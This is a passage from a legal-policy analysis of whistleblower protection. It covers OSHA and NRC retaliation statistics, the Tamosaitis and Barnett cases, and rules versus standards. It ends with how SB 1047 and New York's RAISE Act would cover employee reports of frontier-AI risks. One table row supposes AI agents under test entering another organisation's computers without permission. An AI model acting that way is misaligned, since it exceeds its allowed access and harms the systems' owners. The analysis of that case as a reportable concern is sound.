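Many complaints never reach these statistics. In fiscal 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 cases, or about 24 for every 100. According to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, investigators check whether a complaint meets the minimum legal requirements before they ask the employer to respond. A Bloomberg BNA study cited in the National Law Review's *OSHA Sets Record Whistleblower Investigations* found that only 41 percent of section 11(c) complaints from 2011 to 2013 passed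 this screening.

Some of the rejected complaints had gone to the wrong agency, and OSHA has since changed its online form to redirect such complaints. But OSHA may also reject a complaint before opening a case because the worker's concern fits no statute. The published results therefore leave out these workers and those who never file, although the density of regulation matters most for both groups.

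This selection can even make a lightly regulated industry look better for whistleblowers than a heavily regulated one. Suppose employers in each industry fire 100 people for raising serious safety concerns. In the heavily regulated industry, 80 of them can cite a rule, all 80 file claims, and 20 win, a success rate of 25 percent. In the lightly regulated industry, only 20 can cite a rule, lawyers accept the 10 strongest cases, and 4 win. The success rate there is 40 percent, but 96 of the 100 workers get no remedy, compared with 80 in the heavily regulated industry.

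Settlements are also hard to interpret. OSHA counts them as positive outcomes for the worker, but the terms are usually confidential, so a small payment to avoid legal costs looks the same in the table as a large one. Karlene Petitt's settlement with Delta would not appear as a settlement, because OSHA had dismissed her complaint years earlier.

The statutes also differ in ways unrelated to safety rules. OSHA lists a separate filing deadline, set of remedies and standard of causation for each one. A worker has 30 days to file a retaliation claim under section 11(c), compared with 90 to 180 under the three industry statutes. Section 11(c) also requires the worker to prove that the employer would not have retaliated without the original safety complaint, while the industry statutes use the easier "contributing factor" test.

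The next step after a merit finding also differs. Under the industry statutes, OSHA can order the employer to reinstate the worker, whereas section 11(c) cases go to the Labor Department's lawyers, who decide whether to sue, as Conn Maciel Carey explain. Workers cannot bring that lawsuit themselves, which may be one reason so many settle and so few receive a merit finding.

Even staffing could change the rates. OSHA had about 114 people on whistleblower cases in 2025, down from 145 in 2023. In its 2027 budget request, OSHA proposed to keep only section 11(c) and hand the other 24 statutes, including those for aviation, nuclear power and rail, to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. If claimants in these industries then won more or fewer cases, the cause might be the new investigators rather than a change in safety regulation.

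### Do claimants lose on coverage or on causation?

A better test would look at why workers lose. If the density of regulation affects outcomes, claimants in lightly regulated industries should more often lose because their complaints fall outside the law. OSHA's tables do not show why workers lose. They put every dismissal in one column, whether the worker filed late, reported no violation, or had a boss who did not know about the complaint.

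In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), law professor Richard Moberly studied more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the first three years of the whistleblower provision in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud. Employees won 3.6 percent of the cases decided at the investigation stage and 6.5 percent of those decided by administrative law judges. Congress had given them the same favourable burden of proof as aviation workers, but this often made no difference because many lost on a legal question before anyone weighed the evidence about why their employer had fired them. Moberly concluded that officials had read the Act's protections too strictly and had sometimes misapplied them.

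This supports the idea that the limits of a whistleblower law matter a great deal, but only some of those limits concern the subject of the complaint. Some employees lost because they filed late or because the Act didn't cover their employer, and more rules against fraud would not have helped those employees.

Whistleblowers have still rarely succeeded at the investigation stage. From 2018 to 2023, OSHA found merit in 9, or about 2 percent, of the 475 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints that it either upheld or dismissed. Low success rates like those in aviation and nuclear power are therefore not limited to safety complaints.

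### Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford

Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer, managed research and technology for URS Energy & Construction, a subcontractor on one of the most hazardous nuclear projects in the United States. Bechtel was building a plant at Hanford, in Washington State, to turn radioactive waste into glass. The government had made plutonium for weapons at Hanford and left millions of gallons of the waste in underground tanks.

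Tamosaitis worried that the plant's tanks would not keep the waste mixed. Solids that settled at the bottom could trap explosive hydrogen or collect enough plutonium to start a nuclear chain reaction. Part of Bechtel's fee depended on resolving the mixing problem by the end of June 2010. Tamosaitis thought it was still unresolved, and on July 1 he brought a list of about 50 technical and safety issues to a meeting. The next day, URS removed him from the project and sent him off the site. He kept his salary but spent more than a year in a basement office with little to do.

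He complained to the Labor Department that month. When it had not decided the case after a year, he used the nuclear statute's kick-out right to sue in federal court. URS said it had moved him because Bechtel wanted him gone after he sent an offensive email to outside consultants. The trial court ruled for URS without a trial.

The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Tamosaitis v. URS* in 2014. It found enough evidence for a jury to decide that Tamosaitis's safety complaints had contributed to his removal, even if the pressure had come from Bechtel. It also held that he had a constitutional right to a jury on his claim for money damages. The court dismissed his claim against the Department of Energy, which owned the site, for procedural reasons.

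URS laid him off in 2013, while the appeal was pending. AECOM, which had bought URS, settled the case in August 2015 for $4.1 million without admitting liability.

The dispute on appeal was mainly about why URS had removed him, not about whether a rule covered the mixing problem. Nuclear regulation had given him a firm basis for his claim, but he still lost his job and spent five years in litigation. His success also depended heavily on the kick-out right. Aviation workers do not have that right, so they must wait for the Labor Department however long it takes. OSHA's tables count a case like his as "moved to court", not as a positive outcome.

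### John Barnett at Boeing

John Barnett waited about four years for OSHA to decide his retaliation case against Boeing. He had worked at the company for about 30 years and became a quality manager at its 787 factory in South Carolina. He said that workers had left sharp metal shavings near electrical wiring, that defective parts had gone missing and might have ended up in aircraft, and that managers pressed him not to record problems. He also said managers had marked him down and blocked his transfers for raising these concerns. Boeing denied retaliating against him.

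Barnett filed a complaint under AIR21 in January 2017 and retired that March. The FAA investigated his safety concerns separately and found in 2017 that the factory had lost track of at least 53 parts that did not meet specifications. It told Boeing to correct the problem. FAA rules require manufacturers to keep such parts out of finished aircraft, so Barnett could connect at least this concern to a violation.

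OSHA nevertheless found no reasonable cause to believe that Boeing had retaliated. This was consistent with the FAA's findings, because the FAA had examined the parts, not how Boeing treated Barnett.

Barnett asked for a hearing before an administrative law judge. In March 2024, he was in Charleston to give pre-trial testimony when he died, and investigators concluded that he had taken his own life. A year later, his family sued Boeing for wrongful death in federal court, alleging that its treatment of him had caused the mental illness that led to his death. Boeing settled within months, and no judge or jury decided whether the company had retaliated.

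Two famous cases show that retaliation can follow complaints that clearly fall under safety rules, and that even then a worker may wait years for a decision. They are not evidence of how often retaliation happens in regulated industries.

### What the nuclear regulator finds

The NRC also investigates retaliation, which its own rules prohibit. In 2024, retaliation was the largest category of concern at reactors, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. The agency first asks whether the worker's account, if true, would reasonably suggest retaliation. Only 41 percent of these concerns passed this test.

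By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation concerns raised in 2024, but most of those that warranted investigation were still open. The agency had closed 26 percent of the concerns that passed the first test, and in 83 percent of those closed cases, the worker had withdrawn after being offered mediation or an investigation. These workers may have found another job, lost faith in the process or decided that their case was weak.

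For comparison, the NRC substantiated an average of about 22 percent of all reactor concerns over the previous five years. A technical concern is probably easier to confirm than a manager's motive, because an inspector can often check a valve or a record directly.

The NRC has long found merit in few retaliation claims. The Better Government Association's earlier investigation, *'Nobody Really Cares'*, reported that the Labor Department had found merit in only about 2 percent of whistleblower complaints over roughly six years, still a higher rate than the NRC's. An engineer with 31 years at the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois told the association's reporters that NRC investigators "don't find anything".

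The number of investigations has changed much more than the rules have. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) reports that the NRC's retaliation investigations averaged 40 a year in the four years before the pandemic, then rose from 11 in fiscal 2021 to 23 in fiscal 2025. The NRC did not publish the number of substantiated cases for 2025, so it is unclear whether the extra investigations led to more findings against employers.

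Workers may not feel safe to speak even where no retaliation has been proven, as events at the St. Lucie plant in Florida show. The NRC received 20 allegations from people at the plant in 2024, up from 4 the year before. An assessor's team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that most operators would not take nuclear safety concerns to their managers because of how senior management had behaved. Yet the NRC closed all six of that year's retaliation concerns at the plant without substantiating any, and a third of the workers who raised them had decided not to pursue them. People interviewed in some other departments were willing to speak, and follow-up inspections by March 2025 found no new problems.

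St. Lucie's operators work under the same dense rules as operators at other American reactors, and the same statute protects their complaints, but many still preferred to stay quiet. Such fear can also lower the number of retaliation claims, since an employee who never complains gives the employer nothing to retaliate against.

In August 2020, the NRC proposed fining the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, $606,942 over its treatment of two former employees who had raised concerns. The company contested the penalty. The sum was large for the agency, whose proposed fines for all violations totaled $188,000 in 2024, according to its *Enforcement Program Annual Report*.

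## Do detailed rules protect reporters better than broad standards?

A detailed rule protects an employee better than a broad standard, but only if the rule covers the hazard the employee has found. Jennifer Scott, the preschool director, could check a classroom against a fixed ratio of one teacher to 12 children. A duty to supervise children properly would have covered many more dangers, but the school could then have argued that one teacher for 13 children was proper supervision. Under a management-based rule, coverage depends largely on what the company writes in its own procedures.

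### Who decides what the law requires, and when

The best-known economic analysis of this choice is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Kaplow, a law professor, distinguished rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide in advance when they write a rule, such as a ban on driving above 55 miles per hour, but they leave a court to decide afterwards when they write a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed.

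Writing a rule takes more work than writing a standard because officials have to do the research first. With a standard, drivers, their lawyers and the courts must each work out what it means, which makes it harder to use. Rules therefore make more sense for situations that come up often, since officials do the research once and everyone benefits. People are also more likely to act as the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires.

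Kaplow treated a law's level of detail as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard, since a rule can have dozens of exceptions and a standard can depend on a single factor. Critics often say that rules ban some harmless acts and allow some harmful ones, perhaps because they are comparing a simple rule with a complex standard.

This analysis is mainly about people who have to obey the law, whereas a whistleblower has to judge whether someone else is breaking it. A company can pay for legal advice on a standard and use it for years, but an employee may need the same advice only once, within days and at their own expense. The employee also has to decide whether to report before any judge has looked at the facts.

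Court decisions can gradually make a standard more like a rule, but few such decisions exist for a new technology. Kaplow's point about frequency also suggests that detailed rules will be missing for rare activities. Thousands of companies use pressure vessels, so it is worth a regulator's time to work out how thick the vessels' walls should be. A regulator has less reason to write an equally exact rule for a test that a handful of AI companies run on models they soon replace.

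### Rules about planning

Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) classifies rules by the stage of a company's work they target. Technology-based rules specify equipment or steps, performance-based rules specify results, and management-based rules require planning. A prescriptive rule can be either of the first two types, since a regulator can require a certain kind of valve or set a maximum leak rate.

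They argued that management-based rules are most useful when regulators cannot easily measure results and when companies differ too much, or change too fast, for one technical rule to suit them all. Chemical safety meets both conditions. Serious accidents are rare, no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely, and OSHA's rule on hazardous chemical processes covered more than 25,000 very different facilities. Frontier AI is similar, which may help explain why SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

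Whether a whistleblower is reporting a violation can depend on whether the law requires the company to follow its own plan. A Massachusetts law requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but they don't have to follow the plan, so an employee who reports that the company has abandoned it is not reporting a violation of that law. Federal food-safety rules require companies both to plan and to follow through, so an employee who reports that a meat plant has dropped one of its planned controls is reporting a violation.

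### One pressure vessel under three rules

In this invented example, a chemical plant stores gas in a steel vessel. Corrosion slowly thins the wall, and the vessel could burst if the wall becomes too thin. A regulator could write any of these rules:

- **Prescriptive rule:** the wall must be at least 10 millimetres thick.
- **Open-ended standard:** the operator must take reasonable care to keep the vessel safe.
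- **Management-based rule:** the operator must write an inspection plan and follow it. This operator's plan requires staff to measure the wall at 12 points every year and to shut the vessel down if any reading is below 10 millimetres.

The table shows whether four different reports would describe a violation.

| What the inspector reports | Numerical limit | Reasonable care | Inspection plan |
|---|---|---|---|
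| One of the 12 points measures 9 mm, but the vessel is still running | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| The wall is thick enough, but there are small cracks beside a weld | No | Depends on how dangerous the cracks seem | Only if the plan covers cracks |
| Managers skipped this year's measurements | Only if the wall is too thin | Probably | Yes |
| Nobody measures the wall near the outlet, where corrosion is probably worst | Only if the wall there is too thin | Arguable | No, if the operator can choose the points |

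Under the numerical limit, the inspector needs to know only the limit and the reading. A court can judge the inspector's belief by whether there was good reason to trust the gauge, even if the gauge was faulty. Even if the operator's engineers are right that 9 millimetres is safe, the wall still violates the rule. An inspector who finds cracks has no such limit to rely on, even if the cracks are more dangerous than a thin wall.

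The duty of reasonable care could cover the cracks, but the inspector would need to know how careful operators deal with them. Industry codes, the manufacturer's advice and earlier accidents would help. The operator could easily answer that its engineers had examined the cracks and disagreed with the inspector. James Hitesman, the New Jersey nurse, weakened his own case by describing his dispute with the medical director as a difference of opinion.

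But the inspector only has to show a reasonable belief that the operator was careless. If qualified engineers disagree about the cracks, their disagreement is some evidence that the inspector's view was reasonable. A vague standard may protect many honest complaints once they reach court, even though the inspector could not have relied on that protection beforehand. Under a law that requires an actual violation, as New York's did when Frank Bordell sued, the vagueness would hurt the inspector, who would have to prove that the operator was in fact careless.

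Section 1102.5 refers to statutes, rules and regulations, so it might not protect someone who reports a breach of a duty of care that exists only in judge-made negligence law.

A broad standard protects more reporters than detailed rules if its wider coverage outweighs the added difficulty of showing a reasonable belief in a violation. Suppose detailed rules cover 40 of 100 serious concerns, each reported by one person, and 90 percent of the people who report those 40 can show a reasonable belief. The rules then protect 36 reporters, assuming the law covers every reporter and recipient. Under the same assumption, a standard that covers 90 of the concerns protects more reporters if over 40 percent of the people who report those 90 can show a reasonable belief.

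Under the management-based rule, the inspector needs the plan and evidence of what happened. A court can read the plan much as it would read a regulation. The operator cannot easily call the missed measurements a matter of judgment, because its own plan required them every year. Criterion V gives inspectors at nuclear plants the same advantage. But the inspector who worries about the outlet is criticising the plan itself, and the operator can answer that it considered where to measure and chose 12 other points.

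### How a company can narrow its own duties

The operator could weaken the inspector's position by changing "measure the wall every year" to "measure the wall as appropriate" in the plan, which would make it much harder to show that managers had skipped a measurement. The operator could also leave cracks out of the plan, or extend the interval to three years shortly before a measurement was due.

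Coglianese and Lazer explained why a company might want to do this. In one of their examples, a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal an improvement worth $1 million to it. Its average gain would be $100,000, so it will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a problem that the regulator would force it to spend $2 million to fix, the company would lose $100,000 on average, even before paying for the planning, so it would choose not to plan. If the law requires it to plan anyway, it still has a reason to leave out expensive hazards that inspectors are unlikely to notice.

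Whistleblower protection slightly strengthens this incentive to plan as little as possible, because each specific promise in the plan gives employees something else to report. But not every company does the minimum. In a survey of facilities covered by the Massachusetts law, about 80 percent said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, although the law did not require it. This is only modest evidence of good faith, since the facilities reported on themselves and may have chosen the projects that saved them money.

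Early experience with food safety suggests that regulators can struggle to catch bad plans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected fish processors once a year, and in about half of its inspections the chosen product line was not running, so inspectors could review only the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant, but they could generally judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good.

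A production-line employee might know that a plan leaves out a serious hazard. Inspectors most need this information, but the employee's report may not describe a violation. An employee who reports that the company is ignoring an adequate plan has clearer protection, although an inspector is more likely to discover that without help.

Regulators can limit how far a company narrows its plan by specifying what the plan must contain. The Massachusetts rules require only "a good faith and reasonable effort" to identify ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, which leaves employees with much the same uncertainty as a duty of reasonable care. The Environmental Protection Agency's more specific rules on chemical accidents require written steps on eight subjects, including emergency shutdown and equipment inspections, so an employee can report that one is missing. In *Nosal-Tabor*, the court used a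 similar list to find gaps in the hospital's procedures. OSHA's rule for chemical plants also requires inspections to follow recognised good engineering practice. If the engineering codes recommend that operators measure near the outlet, the inspector could argue that the plan itself violates the rule.

A regulator can also approve plans before companies use them, as Canada did for fish processors. Approval makes it harder for a company to leave an obvious hazard out of its plan. But it can help the employer in a retaliation case, as the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX might have helped Boeing against Curtis Ewbank.

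Regulators can combine different kinds of rules. The Department of Agriculture combined each meat plant's plan with numerical limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. A worker at a plant could report a high test result without showing that the plant had ignored its plan, or report a skipped control without waiting for a bad result.

### Can researchers measure density by counting rules?

Researchers have long measured the amount of regulation roughly by counting pages. In *RegData*, Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin (2014) pointed out that a page can have enormous consequences or almost none, and that some pages are mostly maps or tables. They tried to improve on page counts with a database that estimates how many federal restrictions apply to each industry.

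RegData is based on the Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the rules of federal agencies in 50 subject areas called titles. McLaughlin, Nelson and Powers (2022), in *RegData U.S. 4.1 User's Guide*, describe how a later version works:

1. A program counts five terms that usually signal a duty or a ban: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". It does this for each part of the Code, which usually deals with one topic.
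2. An algorithm estimates the probability that the part is relevant to a given industry. It learned to do this from earlier government documents that named the industries they affected.
3. The program multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results for the industry.

For example, a part with 200 restrictions and a 90 percent probability of relevance would add 180 to an industry's total, while one with 1,000 restrictions and a 5 percent probability would add 50.

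The method works least well for industries that few rules mention. The algorithm needs at least five documents about an industry to learn from, and the main dataset also leaves out industries that it classifies poorly. At the finest level of detail, the dataset includes only 490 of more than 1,000 industries. Some of the missing industries may be lightly regulated ones, which are the most interesting for a study of whistleblower coverage.

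The first version of the database also contained word counts, which allow a crude comparison between aviation and software. From 1997 to 2012, the title on aeronautics and space averaged 2.2 million words, while no title was devoted to software. These counts exaggerate the difference because, as Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin stress, titles do not correspond neatly to industries. A shipowner, for instance, may have to follow rules in the titles on shipping, navigation and transportation. Software companies have to follow rules such as those on copyright, and aviation rules apply to the software that controls an aircraft.

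Even a perfect count would not measure regulatory density, because RegData weights a "must" about keeping receipts the same as one about inspecting a wing. The tax title averaged 9.7 million words, more than four times as many as the aeronautics title.

A count can also be too low, especially where management-based rules apply, because the procedures companies write under them do not appear in the Code. Federal counts also leave out state and local rules.

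Researchers could measure density better by collecting reports of accidents and near misses in an industry and asking lawyers whether, on the facts known beforehand, someone was already violating a binding rule. The share of cases with a violation would be a rough estimate. The lawyers would have to use the rules in force at the time, because regulators often write new ones after an accident. For a new technology, the sample would be small and would leave out kinds of accidents that haven't happened yet.

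## Can a general duty of safety make every serious hazard reportable?

A general-duty clause requires a company to keep people safe even where no specific rule applies, so it alone can make most serious hazards reportable. Which hazards it covers depends on whom the duty protects and from what kinds of harm. The best-known American clause covers danger to a company's own workers but not to the public. Two AI bills contained a duty to the public, but California's governor vetoed one and New York lawmakers removed the duty from the other.

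### The workplace duty

Section 5(a)(1) of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to protect their workers from "recognized hazards" that are likely to kill or seriously injure them. The D.C. Circuit's *Whirlpool Corporation* opinion of 1981 calls it a "catch-all" alongside OSHA's detailed standards. Fairfax (2003), in *Elements necessary for a violation of the General Duty Clause*, an OSHA letter, explained that the agency uses the clause only where no standard covers the hazard. OSHA must then prove that:

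1. the employer failed to remove a hazard to which its employees were exposed;
2. the hazard was recognised;
3. it was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm;
4. there was a feasible and useful way to correct it.

A hazard counts as recognised if either the employer or its industry knew about it, according to the National Law Review. In *American Smelting and Refining Company*, a case before the commission that reviews OSHA's citations (OSHRC), the employer argued that the duty excluded hazards detectable only with instruments. A statement in the Congressional Record supported this view, but the argument failed. If it had succeeded, a similar argument could have excluded many AI hazards, since staff may discover a model's dangerous abilities only through specialised tests.

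An earlier warning can also help prove that an employer recognised a hazard. OSHRC (1980) reviewed a case about a moving table at an Armstrong factory. A judge had found that Armstrong recognised the danger because it had fitted a safer switch after a safety suggestion. The switch later broke.

The four elements determine whether OSHA can penalise the employer. A whistleblower does not have to prove them, because section 11(c) protects any complaint "under or related to" the Act (OSHA, *Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), Section 11(c)*). A worker can therefore complain about a hazard that no OSHA standard mentions and still be protected.

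In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Labor Department rule that protects some workers who refuse a gravely dangerous task. The Court reasoned that the rule helped carry out the general duty. The rule did not entitle workers to pay for the time they refused to work, or let them order the employer to fix the hazard.

The main limit is that employers owe this duty only to their own employees. A worker who reports that a factory could poison a nearby town is not reporting a breach of section 5(a)(1), unless the factory's employees are in danger too.

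Section 11(c) also has the weak procedure described earlier, under which workers have 30 days to complain and cannot bring a private lawsuit. The regulation reproduced by FindLaw lets the Labor Department accept a late complaint in some cases, such as when the employer hid its reason for the dismissal.

### A lawyer who complained about smoke

California's workplace law contains a similar duty. Paul Hentzel, a senior patent attorney at the Singer Company, relied on it when he claimed that Singer had dismissed him in 1979 for seeking a reasonably smoke-free place to work. He also alleged that Singer had moved him to a smokier area and let colleagues antagonise him by smoking next to him.

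In *Hentzel v. Singer Co.* (1982), the California Court of Appeal relied partly on section 6400 of the Labor Code, which requires employers to provide a "safe and healthful" workplace. The duty dates from 1917, and the section does not mention smoke. Presiding Justice Grodin reasoned that employers could not learn about and correct hazards if they were free to fire the people who pointed them out. He read the state's ban on retaliation as protecting good-faith complaints about conditions that an employee reasonably believes are unsafe, whether or not the employer is violating a specific standard.

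Singer replied that only state officials could enforce this ban in court, as under section 11(c). Grodin disagreed, because although a federal court had ruled that Congress created no private right to sue under section 11(c), Hentzel already had a public-policy claim under California law, and the state legislature had not taken it away. The court had only Hentzel's allegations before it, so it did not decide why Singer had dismissed him.

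In 1989, another California appeal court ruled that the same duty did not give workers a right to a smoke-free workplace. The Los Angeles Times' *Worker Denied Smoking Ban at Cal State* reported that David McCoy, a university piano tuner, lost because the university already restricted smoking more than the law required. McCoy wanted the court to order a change, whereas Hentzel wanted a remedy for his dismissal. An employee's complaint can therefore qualify for protection even if the employer turns out to have no duty to remove the hazard.

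This duty would not have helped James Carter, the basketball coach who reported the advice about protein drinks, because the person at risk was a student, not an employee.

### Duties to the public

Section 112(r)(1) of the Clean Air Act also protects people outside the workplace. According to EPA's *The General Duty Clause* (2020), companies that handle extremely hazardous substances must identify the hazards of an accidental release, design and maintain a safe facility, and take the steps necessary to prevent releases. The duty applies "in the same manner and to the same extent" as OSHA's general duty clause.

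EPA's *Which chemicals are covered by the general duty provisions?* explains that the general duty is not limited to listed substances. The agency's more detailed risk-management rule applies only to listed chemicals, according to *Chemical Users* by the law firm Taft. An employee worried about an unlisted but extremely hazardous chemical could therefore report a breach of the general duty. So could the inspector in the earlier example who found cracks in a pressure vessel, if the gas inside was hazardous enough.

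The Clean Air Act's whistleblower clause gives employees 30 days to complain of retaliation to the Labor Department. It protects those who take part in proceedings under the Act or "in any other action to carry out the purposes" of the Act. The nuclear statute's catch-all clause uses almost the same words, and courts have read it fairly narrowly. Retaliation decisions based on section 112(r)(1) are hard to find, so it is unclear how much protection that section and the whistleblower clause offer together.

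Britain's duty to the public is broader still. Under section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, employers must ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that their activities do not expose people outside their workforce to health or safety risks. The section is not limited to particular industries, substances or levels of harm. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA* that the risk must arise from how the employer conducts its business. The duty is so broad that HSE has a separate policy on when to enforce it. British employees have less need to cite section 3 because their whistleblower law also covers reports of danger directly.

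### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have imposed a general duty on developers of the most expensive AI models. California's legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which Newsom signed the following year.

The California Legislature's 2024 bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm,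 or use it themselves except for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

The bill combined this open-ended standard with management-based rules. Each developer had to write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check, and then follow it.

SB 1047 also contained danger-based protection. Employees and some contractors and unpaid advisers could tell the state's Attorney General or Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The bill's main ban on retaliation applied only to reports to those two officials, so the general duty would have mattered more to an employee who complained to a manager. Section 1102.5 protects such complaints if they concern a suspected violation, and a lack of reasonable care would have been a violation.

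### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June 2025, contained a shorter duty. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused in certain ways. "Deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation.

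This version had no whistleblower clause. The bill that the New York State Senate printed in March would have protected employees who reported an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law". Lawmakers dropped that protection before passing the bill. An employee reporting an unsafe deployment as a violation would have had to rely on New York's general whistleblower law.

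Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed an amendment she had negotiated, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the ban on unreasonably risky deployment with duties similar to those in SB 53, such as following a published safety framework. "Due care" appears only in the legislature's statement of intent, which creates no duty for developers to breach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximum penalty for a first violation also fell, from $10 million to $1 million.

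The table shows whether an employee could have reported each of five concerns as a breach of these laws. It leaves out SB 1047's danger-based protection and any other laws the company might have broken.

| Concern | SB 1047 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company released a model without a biological-risk test promised in its published safety framework | Yes | Probably | Yes |
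| An unreleased model gives expert-level help with a pathogen, but the company has broken no promise | Yes, if the company has not taken reasonable care | Only if the company already uses it for ordinary work | No |
| AI agents under test entered another organisation's computers without permission | Yes, if this raised the risk of critical harm and the company did not report it within 72 hours | Same as SB 1047 | Probably not |
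| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are poorly secured, but nobody has stolen them | Yes, if the security is unreasonably weak | Probably, if the company deploys the model | Only if the company is breaking its own framework |
| A chatbot harms many vulnerable users one at a time | Probably not | Probably not | No |

The general duty matters most for the pathogen concern, because the company has broken no promise. Under SB 1047, an employee could have reported a lack of reasonable care before the release, when the company could still prevent the harm. Under the June version of RAISE, the company often would not have committed a violation until it deployed the model, although an employee might have reported a planned violation.

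These laws do little about the chatbot because their drafters were concerned with catastrophes. In the final RAISE text, for example, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident. A general duty may therefore still leave out serious harms that do not fit its definition. The reach of the broad duty in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, to assess and reduce "systemic risks", likewise depends on how that term is defined.

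### Is a general duty too vague?

The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the June version gave the state's attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk. With few court decisions to clarify the term, a developer might have learned what the law required only after a disaster. Justice Baxter similarly complained about lack of notice in *Green*. His complaint has more force here because AI companies have less shared experience of which precautions work.

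SB 1047 partly answered this objection by listing four considerations for judging reasonable care: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Developers also had to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The requirements applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, and companies with that much to spend can afford legal advice. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out this threshold and called the requirements "not onerous".

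Another reply is that the general duty in workplace law covers only "preventable hazards", according to the 1981 *Whirlpool* opinion as reproduced by Justia, so employers are not liable for every accident. The recognition and feasibility tests give employers some protection against penalties for dangers that nobody knew about or could fix.

Industry standards can help show what a careful employer would do, but judges may disagree about how much they prove. In OSHRC's *Cargill, Inc., Nutrena Feed Div*, a judge refused to accept fire-safety standards as proof that the industry recognised a hazard, and a commissioner ordered a review of that decision.

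Courts could apply similar tests to AI. In the pathogen example, the company's own test results would be strong evidence that it recognised the danger. Even if no technical fix existed, the company could delay the release. But the two AI bills did not adopt OSHA's four elements, so courts would have had to decide how much recognition and feasibility mattered.

OSHA's experience suggests that a broad duty can be hard to enforce. Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* gives the four-part test as one reason the clause accounts for so few of the agency's citations. This is less of a problem for whistleblowers, who usually need only a reasonable belief in a violation.

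In the invented example from the first section, the law protected 9 of 100 serious reports in the thin industry. Suppose a general duty covers 90 of the 100 concerns and binds the employer directly. If half of those 90 reporters can show a reasonable belief, and the law covers three quarters of that half, it protects about 34 reports. If only a fifth can show a reasonable belief because the duty is vague, the law still protects 13 or 14. These figures assume that uncertainty about the law deters no one from reporting.

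## What changes when a law protects reports of danger without any violation?

When a law protects reports of danger, an employee doesn't need to cite a rule but must believe, usually on reasonable grounds, that the danger is serious enough. Teresa Chambers, who ran a federal police force, met this test when she told a newspaper that accidents were rising on a road with too few officers. The test is much harder to meet when the harm may never happen or may be years away.

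### Five danger clauses

| Law | Danger that counts | Belief required |
|---|---|---|
| US Whistleblower Protection Act, for most federal civil servants | "A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" | Reasonable |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996, section 43B(1)(d), for workers in any industry | The health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered" | Reasonable |
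| US rail safety statute, 49 U.S.C. § 20109 | "A hazardous safety or security condition" | Good faith |
| New York Labor Law § 740, since January 2022 | "A substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" | Reasonable |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act, since January 2025 | "A substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" | Good faith |

A similar clause protects employees of federal contractors.

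New York's amendment made the largest change. Before 2022, an employee like Frank Bordell had to prove both an actual violation and a danger to the public. Now a reasonable belief in either one is enough. Illinois protected only reports of violations until its amendment took effect.

The rail statute does not require a reported hazard to be "substantial". It is stricter with workers who refuse to work because of a hazard, who must show, among other things, that a reasonable person would have seen an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

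The British clause is the broadest of the five, because a danger to one person can be enough. In *Fincham v HM Prison Service* (2002), the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that a prison employee had disclosed a danger to her own health when she said she was under pressure and stress. Since 2013, workers have also had to reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest, which makes it harder to use the clause for a personal grievance.

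### How a court judged Chambers's warning

Chambers was chief of the United States Park Police, which patrols federal parks, monuments and some roads around Washington. In November 2003, she told a *Washington Post* reporter that her force had too little money and too few officers to keep the public safe. The Interior Department put her on leave three days after the article appeared and dismissed her the following July.

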